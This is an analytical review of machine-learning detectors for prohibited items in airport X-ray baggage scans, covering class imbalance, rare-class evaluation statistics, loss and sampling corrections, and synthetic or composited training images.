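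Having several items in a bag did little to reduce detection accuracy in this study. Cascade R-CNN's mAP50 was 0.83 on the easy set and 0.85 on the hard set. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear drop for the same type of detector, but they used the stricter mAP50:95. Extra items seem to make the boxes less exact without causing many more misses.

The number of training examples was a poor guide to which classes the detectors found difficult:

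- On SIXray, scissors had the fewest examples (918, against 4,624 for pliers), but four of the six detectors scored higher on scissors than on any other class.
- On OPIXray, straight knives had the fewest examples (809) and the lowest AP with all six detectors. But utility knives, which had the most (1,635), came second to last with all six.
- On PIDray, handcuffs and guns had almost the same number of examples (2,096 and 2,178). Cascade R-CNN had an AP of 0.99 on handcuffs in the easy set and 0.16 on guns.

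The scissors result seems to contradict the earlier one, where scissors scored lowest, but the two studies trained their models differently. Isaac-Medina and colleagues trained theirs with boxes around each item, which make a small class much easier to learn than a label for the whole image does. Their training software may also have discarded the harmless images, as Zhang and colleagues describe.

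These results also do not show that rarity is harmless, because none of the three benchmarks, as used in this study, has a real long tail. In PIDray, the least common class has 1,513 training examples, and the most common has little more than three times as many. The one truly rare class in SIXray was the hammer, which Miao and colleagues left out of their experiments because it had so few examples. Public benchmarks therefore provide little evidence about items with ten or fifty training images, which are the ones an assessor should worry about.

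Cani and colleagues had also found guns among the hardest items in PIDray. The low score for guns may arise because those in the easy set are unlike the ones the detectors learned from. The median gun in the training images has less than half the area of the median gun in the easy set, but about the same area as the median gun in the hidden set. Deliberate concealment seems a less likely reason, because all six detectors in the study by Isaac-Medina and colleagues detected guns worst in the easy set and best in the hidden set.

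The misses in the hidden set are consistent with this. According to the study's table, the guns that five of the six detectors missed there were larger than usual, although the text describes them as smaller. Since PIDray's researchers prepared only 2 to 15 physical examples of each item, one or two unfamiliar guns could account for much of this. Size is probably a proxy for some other difference, such as the model of gun or the scanner, and only someone with the original records could tell which.

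### Rare classes are hard to measure

When a rare class has few test images, its detection rate is uncertain. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5% takes 59 independent scans without a miss. At the same confidence, 30 scans without a miss only show that the rate is below about 10%, and 300 show that it is below about 1%. In general, the upper limit on the miss rate after n scans without a miss is about 3/n.

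An 80/20 split of SIXray's 60 hammers would leave 12 for testing. A detector that found all 12 could still have a true miss rate of 22%, so a reported detection rate of 100% would be accurate but almost useless.

Repeated scans of the same object provide less evidence than scans of different objects. Suppose a tester scans ten knives 30 times each, and results for the same knife have a correlation of 0.1. The 300 scans are then equivalent to about 300 / (1 + 29 × 0.1) = 77 independent ones, and a perfect score only puts the miss rate below about 4%. PIDray has thousands of images of some classes but at most 15 physical examples of any, so a high score on it is good evidence about those objects but weaker evidence about others of the same type.

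Small classes also make it hard to tell whether a remedy worked. A tester needs about 200 independent trials before the change and 200 after it to have an 80% chance of confirming that a detection rate has risen from 80% to 90%. With 12 hammers, the tester could not reliably distinguish that improvement from chance variation.

### Auditing the data and the detector

An audit can begin by counting the training scans and physical items of each type, as the assessment plan already includes these counts for the test data. The auditor also checks that the training and test sets share no bags, then breaks the counts down by conditions such as scanner, viewing angle, overlap with other objects and size in the image. Scanner and size are easy to get from the files, but someone will have to look at a random sample of images to judge angle and overlap.

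The number of combinations grows quickly. For example, twelve classes, three scanners and three levels of clutter make 108 combinations, and 300 scans of each would total 32,400. Few assessors can collect that many, so they should concentrate on the most dangerous items and on combinations that are rare in the training data. The report should list any combination with no test images as untested. Assessors can also easily compare missed items with all items, as Isaac-Medina and colleagues did, because this needs only the bounding boxes.

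Next, the auditor needs the detection rate for every class and condition at the alarm threshold the site will use, each with a confidence interval. If a detector finds 45 of 50 items, its detection rate is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from 79% to 96%. If it finds 450 of 500, the interval runs from 87% to 92%. These intervals use Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples. The auditor also needs the false-alarm rate on harmless bags for each scanner.

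In a table of 36 detection rates, one or two of the 95% intervals will miss the true value by chance. The lowest rate is also likely to be below its true value, because chance helped make it the lowest. It makes sense to retest the poorest results on new scans before paying for a remedy. Otherwise, the rate may rise on the next test even if the remedy has no effect, and the developer will credit the remedy.

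Labels also need checking, especially for rare classes. If only 0.1% of SIXray's harmless images contained an unlabelled prohibited item, that would be about 1,050 images, more than the count for scissors. Training on these images would push the detector to treat prohibited items as harmless. Careful annotation reduces this risk but does not remove it. PIDray's volunteers spent about three minutes on each image, or some 200 images in a day of around ten hours, and the researchers had to check the results several times.

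An auditor can review every label in the smallest classes and a random sample in the others, with two people judging each image independently. The best place to look for unlabelled items is among the detector's most confident false alarms, since some of these will turn out to be correct. The auditor can then estimate how many items remain by checking a random sample of images labelled harmless. If 3,000 such images contain no unlabelled item, the true share of these images that contain one is probably below 0.1%. After correcting the labels, the auditor must recalculate the detection and false-alarm rates, because the original rates counted an unlabelled knife as a false alarm if the detector found it and left it out if the detector missed it.

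If a class still has a low detection rate, the developer can retrain the detector with half of that class's examples. A much lower rate after retraining suggests that the class has too few examples and that more would help. If the rate hardly changes, more images of the same kind probably won't raise it much, and the auditor should look at the conditions in which the misses occur.

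## Correcting imbalance through the loss, the sampling and the model

If developers can't collect more examples of a rare class, they can change how training uses the ones they have. The simplest options are to weight errors on rare classes more heavily in the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) or to show the network images of rare classes more often. Researchers working on X-ray images have also altered the network itself. Focal loss, the best known of these corrections, dates from 2017, but in 2026 Hossain and colleagues still listed class imbalance among the main challenges for X-ray detection.

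### Weights and repeats

Focal loss takes the ordinary loss for a box, −log(p), and multiplies it by a factor that shrinks as p, the probability given to the right answer, rises:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^g · log(p)

The developer chooses g, usually setting it to 2. With g = 2, an easy box with p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss, and a hard one with p = 0.1 keeps 81%. In the earlier example of a thousand easy background boxes and one hard knife, focal loss cuts the total background loss from 10 to 0.001 but the knife's loss only from 2.3 to 1.9.

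Focal loss takes no account of how common a class is, so it helps a rare class only to the extent that the detector finds its examples hard. Class-balanced weights use the class counts directly. They multiply the loss on every example of a class by

w = (1 − b) / (1 − bⁿ)

where n is the number of examples and b is a constant slightly below 1. Cui and colleagues proposed this in 2019, on the reasoning that each new example of a class adds less information than the last because it resembles what the network has already seen. With b = 0.999, 50 examples count as 49, 5,000 count as 993, and no class can count as more than 1,000. A class of 50 examples therefore weighs about 20 times as much per example as a class of 5,000. Weighting by inverse frequency would make it 100 times.

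The ratio depends heavily on b, and with b = 0.9999 it is 79. *Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-ray Classification* (2026) used that value for 30 kinds of medical finding and also sampled images of rare findings more often. The two corrections multiply when combined, so an example with 20 times the weight that appears five times as often has 100 times the influence.

Repeat sampling usually sets the number of appearances per pass through the data by this rule:

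r = max(1, √(t / f))

Here f is the share of training images that contain the class, and t is the share below which repetition starts. If t is 1% and f is 0.04%, each image containing the class appears five times per pass. The square root makes the correction milder, since matching the frequency of a class at the threshold would take 25 appearances.

In screening data, f depends heavily on whether the developer counts harmless bags. Suppose that each of SIXray's 60 hammers is in a separate image. Among the 8,929 images with items, f is 0.67% and each hammer image appears 1.2 times on average. Among all of the dataset's roughly one million images, f is 0.006% and each hammer image appears 13 times on average. If the software silently discards images without boxes, each hammer image will appear only 1.2 times on average.

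Repeating an image also repeats every common item in it. *Exponentially Weighted Instance-Aware Repeat Factor Sampling for Long-Tailed Object Detection Model Training* (Ahmed, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) therefore accounts for the number of objects in a class as well as the number of images containing it, and replaces the square root with an exponential function. It reports 22% better detection than a baseline with no correction for imbalance. The images came from drones used to look for emergencies, so the method may be worth trying on baggage but has not yet been shown to work there.

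### What a larger weight costs

None of these corrections adds new images of hammers. A network that repeatedly sees the same few scans can memorise them, including the bags around the hammers, and then miss a hammer of another shape. *X-ray Insights Unleashed* (2025), another study of chest X-rays, warns that resampling can make a network overfit rare classes in this way and underfit common ones. A partial remedy, which Kang and colleagues proposed in 2020, is to train the whole network on the original, imbalanced data and then rebalance only the final classifier.

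Class weighting also magnifies label errors, so one wrong label in a class with a weight of 20 does as much damage as 20 would in an unweighted class. Focal loss increases the relative influence of missing labels. If annotators overlooked a knife and the detector finds it with 90% confidence, training treats the box as background with p = 0.1 and keeps 81% of its loss, while correctly rejected background keeps almost none. The developer should therefore check the labels before applying either correction.

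Weights also increase false alarms, as the earlier hammer calculation shows. Without weights, the upward and downward pushes on the hammer score balanced at 0.5%. With a weight of 20 on each hammer, the pushes balance when 20 × 60 × (1 − p) = 12,217 × p, which gives p = 0.09. The weight multiplies the odds by 20, so an object with a real 10% chance of being a hammer gets a score of 69%. A detector with an alarm threshold of 0.5 then raises an alarm for any object with a real chance above about 5%.

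The scores are then poorly calibrated, so they no longer match how often the detector is right. A developer who knows the weight can divide the odds by it to recover rough probabilities. Focal loss also distorts scores, by pulling them towards 0.5. For boxes that are right 90% of the time, the score that minimises focal loss with g = 2 is about 0.69. The developer needs to set the alarm threshold again after any change of loss.

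Multiplying the odds of every hammer score by 20 does not change the order of the boxes, so the AP for hammers stays the same. The developer could have got the same alarms without retraining by lowering the original detector's threshold for hammers to about 0.05. A published gain in detection rate at an unchanged threshold is therefore no evidence that the network has learned anything about hammers. A higher AP is better evidence, because it requires the network to rank real hammers above other objects more often.

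Extra false alarms for rare classes also raise the site's overall false-alarm rate. Suppose a detector has twelve classes and each raises a false alarm on 0.4% of harmless bags, independently of the others. The site's false-alarm rate is then 4.7%. If a correction triples the rate for three rare classes, the site's rate rises to 7.0%. To bring it back down, the operator has to raise some thresholds and may lose detections of common items.

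This trade-off is also common outside screening. According to *Solving the long-tailed distribution problem by exploiting the synergies and balance* (2025), earlier methods often improved performance on rare classes but reduced it on common ones. The paper describes this as useful in medical diagnosis and fraud detection but harmful in email filtering, where the common class matters more. The common classes at a checkpoint include guns and knives, so detecting more hammers but fewer knives may leave passengers less safe.

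### Ignoring harmless images that are already easy

The paper that introduced SIXray also proposed a correction for the dataset's class imbalance, called class-balanced hierarchical refinement (CHR). An ordinary network classifies an image from its last and most abstract layer of features. CHR takes features from three levels and passes information from each higher level down to the one below, where it helps to filter out irrelevant objects. A classifier at each level then estimates which items are present, and the network averages the three estimates.

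The loss in CHR always counts the classes present in an image. It counts an absent class at a given level only if the network scores that class above a fixed limit and every higher level also counted it. This resembles focal loss with a sharp cut-off instead of a gradual one. Despite its name, the loss does not use class counts, so it corrects the surplus of harmless images more directly than differences in frequency between classes such as hammers and pliers.

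Miao and colleagues added CHR to five networks and tested them on all three SIXray subsets. The mean AP rose every time. The largest gain was on SIXray1000, the subset with the highest share of harmless bags, where a network called DenseNet went from 0.39 to 0.48:

| Class | DenseNet | DenseNet with CHR |
|---|---|---|
| Gun | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Knife | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Wrench | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Pliers | 0.18 | 0.22 |
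| Scissors | 0.14 | 0.44 |

Scissors, the rarest of the five classes, account for two-thirds of the total gain. A correction for imbalance should help the rarest class most, but the effect depends on the network. On the same subset, the gain for scissors was 0.27 with Inception-v3 and only 0.05 with ResNet101. On SIXray100, results for scissors got slightly worse with ResNet34.

Miao and colleagues also tested whether the networks located objects correctly. They took the point of strongest response to each class and counted a hit if it fell inside the true box. Averaged over the classes, DenseNet's hit rate on SIXray1000 improved from 35% to 44%. For scissors, it fell from 11% to 6%, so the network would give an operator little help in finding them. Yet the network had become much better at recognizing that an image contained scissors, so it may have been responding to something else that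 such bags tend to contain.

A further experiment separated the effects of the loss and the network design. On SIXray1000, ResNet34 alone had a mean AP of 0.333, and combining features from three levels raised it to 0.348. Adding only the new loss to this combination raised mean AP to 0.379, adding only the refinement step raised it to 0.364, and adding both raised it to 0.387. The loss seems to contribute more than the refinement step, and it is simpler to add to another model.

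These tests left out the hammers, and Miao and colleagues did not try the loss on a second X-ray dataset. They did test the refined network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where it reduced the error rate by just under one percentage point. They switched the weights off for that test because ImageNet is balanced.

### Deciding first whether there is any item

In PIDray's second edition, Zhang and colleagues treat "no prohibited item" as the dominant class and the twelve kinds of prohibited item as the tail. They put a small classifier between the detector's backbone and the part that draws boxes, which estimates whether the image contains any prohibited item. If the score is above 0.5, the image continues to the second stage, which identifies and locates the items. Otherwise the system treats the bag as harmless.

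The second stage can then learn from images with prohibited items without also processing a large number of harmless ones. Some training batches contain very few images with prohibited items, so Zhang and colleagues multiply the second stage's loss by the fraction of such images in the batch to keep training stable.

The split raised the mean average precision (mAP50:95) of Cascade Mask R-CNN from 0.637 to 0.654, and that of DDOD, a one-stage detector, from 0.636 to 0.645. The full method produced a larger gain on deliberately hidden items, raising Cascade Mask R-CNN from 0.468 to 0.530. However, it also includes new attention modules, and no experiment measures how much of that gain comes from the split.

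These scores are averages over the twelve classes. There is little reason to expect the split to help the rarest item, because removing the harmless bags still leaves a class with 60 examples alongside classes with thousands.

The split also adds a way to miss a prohibited item. If the first stage sends on 96% of the bags that contain prohibited items, and the second finds 90% of the items in those bags, the system finds about 86% overall. Unusual items are probably the most likely to be missed at the first stage because they look least like the training data. A buyer should ask what the first stage's detection rate is for each type of item and whether the site can lower the limit of 0.5.

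Zhang and colleagues also built a version that names the items in an image without drawing boxes. Its loss is similar to focal loss but has separate exponents for classes that are present and absent. For every network except ResNet-101, they set both exponents to zero, which reduces it to the ordinary loss. They do not explain the choice, but it suggests that focusing on hard examples did little to help those networks.

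### Losses for outlines

Two papers from an overlapping group of researchers apply imbalance corrections to segmentation, in which the network marks the pixels that belong to each item. *Balanced affinity loss for highly imbalanced baggage threat contour-driven instance segmentation* (Ahmed, Obeid and colleagues, 2022) introduces a single loss designed to deal with class imbalance, similar-looking classes and the outlines of items. It reports IoU improvements of 7.76%, 25.81% and 8.78% over the best earlier methods on three public baggage datasets. *Baggage Threat Detection Under Extreme Class Imbalance* (Ahmed, Velayudhan and colleagues, 2022) combines several existing corrections and reports mean IoU gains of 9.52% on SIXray, 11.32% on OPIXray and 10.98% on COMPASS-XP.

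IoU measures how well the marked pixels cover an item, so neater outlines can raise it even if the network finds no more items.

The method is aimed at extreme imbalance, so it is odd that the largest of the three gains was on OPIXray, a dataset with fairly even class sizes and no harmless bags. The gain may come from the imbalance between item and background pixels, which exists in any X-ray image, or from some other improvement in the network. Either way, it is weak evidence that the method would help with an item that has ten training images.

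### PAD-F and its earlier version

*PAD-F* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest published gains for a rare class in X-ray images. The method adds artificial training images of rare items and a module that uses the other objects in the bag as context. It was called DBNet in an earlier version of the preprint.

Both versions cut rare items out of their own scans and merge them into others by Poisson blending. This technique calculates new pixel values f for the pasted region Ω by solving

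minimise ∬ |∇f − ∇g|² over Ω, with f = f* on the edge of Ω

where g is the cut-out item and f* is the scan that receives it. In words, the result keeps the item's internal changes in brightness and matches the surrounding scan at the edge, which avoids a visible seam. PAD-F also has a rule for choosing where to paste. It compares how strongly materials absorb X-rays and picks positions where the item should be hard to see, so that the network gets difficult examples.

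The blending is less faithful to X-ray physics than its description suggests. The formula uses the receiving scan only at the edge of the region, so it erases any detail behind the item, which a real scan would show. The images may still be useful for training.

The context module takes the k candidate boxes with the highest scores, merges their features, and adds the result to each box's own features before the final classification. Nearby objects can then help identify an ambiguous one. The risk is that the network learns how ordinary passengers pack, and someone hiding an item may pack differently.

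HiXray, the main test dataset, has eight classes, most of them everyday things such as laptops, phones and bottles of water. The rarest is the non-metallic lighter, the only class that the researchers mark as belonging to the tail. They added the method to five detectors:

| Detector | Lighter, AP before | Lighter, AP after | All classes, mAP50 before | All classes, mAP50 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
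| Faster R-CNN | 0.320 | 0.417 | 0.842 | 0.852 |
| Sparse R-CNN | 0.151 | 0.297 | 0.808 | 0.832 |
| RetinaNet | 0.017 | 0.189 | 0.790 | 0.818 |
| CenterNet | 0.146 | 0.243 | 0.824 | 0.837 |
| ATSS | 0.283 | 0.407 | 0.835 | 0.856 |

Gains of 0.10 to 0.17 on five different detectors are unlikely to be luck. However, lighters remain by far the hardest class. With Faster R-CNN, the improvement also came with a drop in AP from 0.71 to 0.68 on cosmetics and from 0.96 to 0.94 on tablets, and a slight drop in the average over the seven other classes.

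Before the correction, RetinaNet found hardly any lighters, even though it uses focal loss by design. Its architecture differs from the other detectors' in more than the loss, so the comparison is rough, but focal loss clearly was not enough to make it detect the rare class reliably.

Most of the improvement comes from the extra blended images. With Faster R-CNN, the images alone raised the AP on lighters from 0.320 to 0.412, while the context module alone raised it to 0.368. Using both raised it to 0.417, so a developer could leave out the module and lose only 0.005.

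There is less evidence for the placement rule. The largest gain in the DBNet version was 0.172, and PAD-F reports the same figure even though it describes a more elaborate placement method. A comparison with the same number of items blended at random positions would be needed to show that the rule matters.

On PIDray, the overall gains were between 0.003 and 0.016. The gain on guns was about 0.09 with RetinaNet and ATSS but less than 0.02 with the other three detectors. The DBNet version describes PIDray as balanced, so these results do not show whether the gain on rare items carries over to a second dataset.

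### Do methods made for photographs fail on X-ray images?

Wang and colleagues justify a special method by claiming that corrections developed for photographs generally perform poorly on X-ray images. They argue that simple copy-and-paste works in photographs because an object looks much the same wherever it appears, whereas its colour in an X-ray depends on what it overlaps. They add that X-ray images lack fine surface texture, so a rare item has fewer distinguishing features. In one of their examples, a detector mistakes the head of a hammer for a wrench.

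Both reasons are plausible, but the published comparison is weak support for the claim. The DBNet version trained a detector on HiXray with several losses and reported these AP scores for lighters:

| Loss or method | AP on lighters |
|---|---|
| Untreated Faster R-CNN | 0.320 |
| Cross-entropy, the ordinary loss | 0.323 |
| Focal loss | 0.302 |
| GHM loss | 0.301 |
| Seesaw loss | 0.355 |
| DBNet's blended images | 0.412 |

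Focal loss and GHM loss did slightly worse than no correction. Both were designed for one-stage detectors, where the main problem is that background boxes far outnumber objects, so their failure to help a rare class in a two-stage detector may have nothing to do with X-rays. Seesaw loss, designed to stop common classes from suppressing rare ones, did improve the score. Showing that X-rays are the cause would require training the same detector with the same losses on photographs with a similar imbalance and finding larger gains.

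The comparison also sets new training images against changes to the loss. The scores in the DBNet row match those for the blended images alone in every class, so the comparison supports a different, more useful conclusion that adding examples of a rare item helped more than giving the existing ones extra weight.

Small differences in this table are not very reliable. The ordinary loss appears to be the one that untreated Faster R-CNN already uses, so the top two rows should be nearly identical. Their scores are nearly identical for lighters, but for cosmetics they are 0.71 and 0.67. If two equivalent models can differ by 0.04, the drops in score with focal loss and GHM and the gain with Seesaw could all be due to chance.

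### Gains at a site's own false-alarm rate

The results for CHR, PIDray's split and PAD-F are all reported in AP, not as detection rates at a false-alarm rate that a site would accept. The two measures can differ widely when most test bags are harmless. The description of SIXray1000 implies a test set of about 210,000 harmless images and 200 with items. A false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 2,100 false alarms, so precision would be below 9% even if the network found every item. AP on this subset therefore depends almost entirely on performance at false-alarm rates far below 1%. At a checkpoint that tolerates 5%, the gain on scissors might be much smaller than the rise from 0.14 to 0.44 suggests, or there might be no gain.

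Independent replication is also scarce. *Exploring X-Ray Prohibited Item Detection From Long-Tailed Learning Perspective* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats the whole task as a long-tail problem, but the team includes Ruyi Ji, who helped to create PIDray, and Renshuai Tao, joint first author of PAD-F. Confirmation from a group with no stake in these methods would be more convincing, especially on scans from another type of machine.

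A developer can test an imbalance correction more fairly than most published studies do by comparing detectors at the same total false-alarm rate for the site, say 5%. The developer first gives each class in the uncorrected detector its own alarm threshold, using a set of harmless bags to choose thresholds that produce that rate. The developer then trains the corrected detector several times from different random starting points, sets its thresholds on the same bags, and compares detection rates on physical items that neither model has seen. A second set of harmless bags shows whether both stay at 5%.

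Many rare classes have so few scans that this test can detect only a very large gain. Separate thresholds are then a sensible first step because they need no retraining and are easy to reverse. A mild class-balanced weight is a reasonable next step if the common classes keep their detection rates.

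## Adding composited and generated training images

Reweighting and repetition don't add views of a hammer from a new angle or in a new bag. That takes more images, and most of the vendors that CASRA surveyed said that training needs hundreds if not thousands for each type of item. Sun, Zhu and colleagues estimate in *Taming Generative Synthetic Data for X-ray Prohibited Item Detection* (2025) that collecting one image can take up to a minute, and PIDray's volunteers spent about three minutes labelling each one. At those rates, 300 labelled scans of one type of item would take about 20 hours, which most developers could manage. Getting many different firearms, and permission to scan them, is probably harder. Harmless bags go through scanners all day, so developers have good reason to add prohibited items to those scans artificially.

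### Altered copies of real scans

The easiest artificial images to make are altered copies of real ones. A developer flips, rotates or resizes a scan, or adds noise, and adjusts the bounding boxes to match. Flips are usually safe because a bag can enter the scanner either way round. Colour changes that work well for photographs are riskier for scans, where colour represents material and a shift can make steel look like plastic.

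Bhowmik, Wang and Gaus (2019), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, point out that such copies add no new items and no new overlaps between objects. Rotating a flat picture doesn't reveal another side of the item either. Copies may help a detector cope with noise or an unusual position on the belt, but sixty hammers remain the same sixty hammers. (Training on changes chosen to mislead the model is a separate technique, meant as a defence against attacks.)

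*Balanced X-ray Security Dataset and Enhanced YOLO for Contraband Detection* builds a balanced set of 13,728 images in 12 classes from SIXray and PIDray, using four simple transformations and randomly removing images from common classes. Pooling the two datasets probably helps with hammers more than any of the transformations, because PIDray has many real hammers. But if nearly all the hammers come from one dataset's scanners, a detector may learn to associate hammers with those scanners' colours.

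### Projecting an item into a harmless bag

Threat image projection (TIP) inserts the image of a prohibited item into the scan of a harmless bag. According to Rogers and colleagues, it was first developed for baggage, where it helps to train and assess operators, who rarely see a real threat. It also saves labelling time when training detectors, because the item's position is already known.

Suppose an item lets 40% of the beam through, and the part of the bag where it will go lets 50% through. The bag halves the beam and the item passes 40% of what is left, so 20% reaches the sensor. A program can reproduce this by multiplying the two transmissions, but other ways of combining the images give the wrong brightness:

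| Method | Transmission where item and bag overlap |
|---|---|
| Multiplying, as in a real scan | 20% |
| Pasting the item over the bag, as in a photograph | 40% |
| Averaging the two images equally | 45% |

Pasting an item into a bag image removes the bag's contents from the overlap. Averaging the two images can show more of the beam getting through than the item alone would allow, which is physically impossible. For this reason, Wen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *OneFocus*, reject Mixup, a common technique that blends two images by weighted averaging. They instead add the logarithms of the two images and convert the sum back, which is equivalent to multiplying the images. They put the cut-out item on a white canvas so that the rest of the bag stays the same, since white means the whole beam gets through.

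Even multiplication is only approximate for a beam with many energies. Suppose low and high energies each contribute half of a reading. The item passes 20% of the low-energy half and 60% of the high-energy half, for an average of 40%. The bag passes 30% and 70%, for an average of 50%. Together they pass 6% and 42%, so the true reading is 24%, but multiplying the two averages gives 20%. A developer with access to the low- and high-energy images from a dual-energy scanner can reduce this error by multiplying the item and bag images at each energy separately and colouring the result afterwards. With only the coloured picture, the error is harder to control, because the scanner's colour table doesn't follow the Beer–Lambert law.

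Researchers can also simulate the item itself. Rogers and colleagues describe work by White and others that simulated how X-rays pass through a threat and how the sensor responds, then multiplied the result into real cargo scans. This method can show an item from any angle if there is an accurate model of its shape and materials.

*A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)* (2020) extends projection to CT volumes. Multiplication doesn't work there because two objects can't occupy the same voxel, so the program has to find free space in the bag. Metal causes streaks elsewhere in the volume, so a realistic insertion has to add those too.

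### Real and composited images compared

Akcay and Breckon cite three studies in their survey as evidence that projection improves detection. The comparison by Bhowmik and colleagues was less encouraging. They had 7,603 real images of firearms, firearm parts and knives, and made an equally large composited set from 3,366 harmless scans and 123 separate items. They also made a mixed set of the same size, half real and half composited. These are the AP scores of their best detector, a Faster R-CNN, on real test images:

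| Training images | Firearms | Firearm parts | Knives | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Composited | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Half real, half composited | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

The mixed set replaced half of the real images with composited ones, whereas a developer would normally keep all the real images. Its results therefore don't show that adding composited images does harm. To find out whether the composited half helped, Bhowmik and colleagues would have had to train another detector on the real half alone.

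The comparison also put the composited images at a disadvantage. The real training and test images came from a random split of one collection, so the same knives may well appear in both. The composited images used different items, only 123 in total, and each appeared about 62 times on average. Bhowmik and colleagues attribute much of the gap to this difference. In one example they show, the detector trained on composited images missed knives that looked very different from those in its training images.

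The images were also physically wrong. The blending formula weights the item at 90% and the bag at 10%, so the item and bag in the earlier example would give 41% instead of 20%. The inserted items therefore look almost as clear as they would in an empty tray. Together, these problems make the study a poor test of whether physically correct projection helps when added to real data. It does show that a detector trained without any real scans of bags containing prohibited items can reach an mAP of 0.78, which may be useful to a developer who only has scans of the items on their own.

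### Painting new items into real scans

Generative models produce new images that resemble the ones they learned from. Earlier baggage researchers used generative adversarial networks (GANs) to create new items, which they then inserted into images of bags. In a GAN, one network produces images and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. Sun and colleagues use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and can then turn random noise into a picture that matches a text description.

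Xsyn starts from GLIGEN, a public diffusion model that accepts a class name and a box for the object's position, and trains it further on a dataset's own scans until it can repaint part of a scan. A second public model, SAM, outlines the objects in a real bag. Xsyn then picks an object that hardly overlaps any labelled item, chooses a prohibited class of roughly the right size, and has the diffusion model paint an item of that class in its place, leaving the rest of the bag unchanged.

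The new item rarely fills its box exactly, so the program corrects the label. While generating a pair of scissors, for example, the diffusion model computes a map of how strongly each part of the image relates to the word "scissors". The program passes points from the strongest region to SAM, which traces the item, and then draws a tight box around the tracing. Generated items also tend to look too clear, so the program blends part of another object from the same bag over each one, with a weight of 30%.

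Sun and colleagues trained a transformer-based detector called DINO on PIDray's 29,454 training images, with and without various kinds of artificial images, and tested it on 18,220 real ones. The mAP in this table is the stricter mAP50:95:

| Artificial images added | mAP | AP on guns | AP on knives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.684 | 0.296 | 0.387 |
| Items projected into bags | 0.690 | 0.274 | 0.431 |
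| GAN items inserted into bags (SAGAN) | 0.695 | 0.296 | 0.407 |
| Whole scans from GLIGEN | 0.649 | 0.280 | 0.325 |
| Existing items repainted by Xsyn | 0.691 | 0.355 | 0.361 |
| New items painted in by Xsyn | 0.707 | 0.368 | 0.445 |

Painting new items into training images raised mAP by 0.023 compared with training on real data alone. On deliberately hidden items, mAP rose from 0.521 to 0.541. Sprayers, guns and knives account for about three-quarters of the overall gain. Sprayers improved from 0.562 to 0.635, while pliers, handcuffs and lighters each lost less than 0.01.

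The new images with their original boxes added 0.012, about half of the gain. Correcting the boxes added 0.007, and the blended objects added 0.004. Generating whole scans made the detector worse than using no artificial images, which Sun and colleagues attribute to unrealistic backgrounds.

The classes that gained most were difficult but not rare. Every class in PIDray has at least 1,513 training examples, so the diffusion model had plenty of guns to learn from. The experiment doesn't show whether the method works for rare classes, which need it most. With only ten examples, the model might produce near-copies of them or objects that only vaguely resemble guns.

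Some of the gain may also come from longer training, because all the detectors made six passes through their training data and those with added images therefore had more training steps. Sun and colleagues chose settings such as the 30% weight by comparing scores on PIDray, which makes the final score slightly optimistic. Their projection baseline is the method of Bhowmik and colleagues, so Xsyn has not been compared with physically correct projection.

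Gains elsewhere were smaller. On HiXray, mAP rose from 0.493 to 0.504, and on OPIXray it rose from 0.395 to 0.401 while mAP50 stayed almost the same. With another detector, ATSS, the gain on PIDray was only 0.003. Giving DINO a stronger backbone raised its mAP from 0.684 to 0.761 without any artificial images, so a developer with an older network should probably upgrade that first.

### Follow-up work in 2026

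Wen and colleagues added 3,000 composited images of heavily overlapped items to a dataset of 52,124 images and used it to train OneFocus, a model that answers questions about scans. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 64.7% without the composited images to 72.8% with them, a surprisingly large gain from 6% of the data. The result would be more convincing if they had also tried adding 3,000 real images for comparison. Better question answering also may not carry over to detection rates, and they acknowledge that the model still has trouble locating items precisely.

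*Falcon* (2026) collected 7,000 scans of bags containing inert parts of dismantled explosive devices, then used a generative model to make variants with one part painted over. The two versions of a bag differ only in that part, so training on both should discourage a model from relying on the rest of the bag. The same idea could help with ordinary prohibited items, especially if they tend to appear in the same few bags.

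### Who supplies the data

In August 2026, Passenger Terminal Today reported that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had launched a dataset of 250 synthetic images of carry-on bags. Cignal, a small company in Pennsylvania, produced them with DHS funding. According to HSToday's *DHS Science and Technology Directorate Launches Synthetic Baggage Image Tool*, they are CT images that resemble scans from TSA's latest machines, and developers can request them on Cignal's website. A DHS programme manager said that few images of specially prepared bags are available for training and developers must be vetted to see them.

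The dataset helps new developers get started, but it is too small to help much with rare items. Even if every bag contained one prohibited item, twelve types would average only about 21 examples each. The announcement doesn't include the number of bags that contain one.

There is also no published detection result showing whether training on the images helps. Cignal (2022) said when it received an earlier round of funding that it would test the accuracy, utility and realism of its synthetic CT data, and a developer should ask for the results. In FedScoop's *DHS taps dataset of baggage images to improve TSA scans*, a DHS spokesperson said synthetic data could support testing and evaluation as well as development. Using it for evaluation seems premature without evidence that scores on synthetic bags predict scores on real ones.

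European researchers describe a similar shortage. The EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026) reports that a policy brief of 26 February 2026, *From Data to Detection*, concludes that weapon detectors remain "data constrained". Firearm parts are a particular problem because they rarely appear in baggage and authorities are seizing more of them relative to complete firearms. New manufacturing methods also change how parts look in a scan, so old images may not resemble new items.

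The brief proposes a European reference library of X-ray and other sensor data for training and testing. The case for one is strong, although the project behind the brief develops AI for recognising weapons and would presumably benefit. A shared collection of real scans would give developers more varied items to project into bags. If its managers kept some items secret, the library could also provide a fair test.

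### How artificial images can mislead

Inserting an item can leave traces, such as a faint edge or a patch with less noise than its surroundings. If every such patch in the training data contains a prohibited item, the detector may learn to look for the patch. It would then do well on artificial images and miss real items. Developers can prevent this by inserting harmless objects, such as umbrellas, in the same way and leaving them unlabelled. They can also test a finished detector on both inserted and real umbrellas. If it raises more alarms on the inserted ones, it has probably learned to recognise the insertion. Images like those in *Falcon* carry the opposite risk, since a repainted patch there always means that something is missing.

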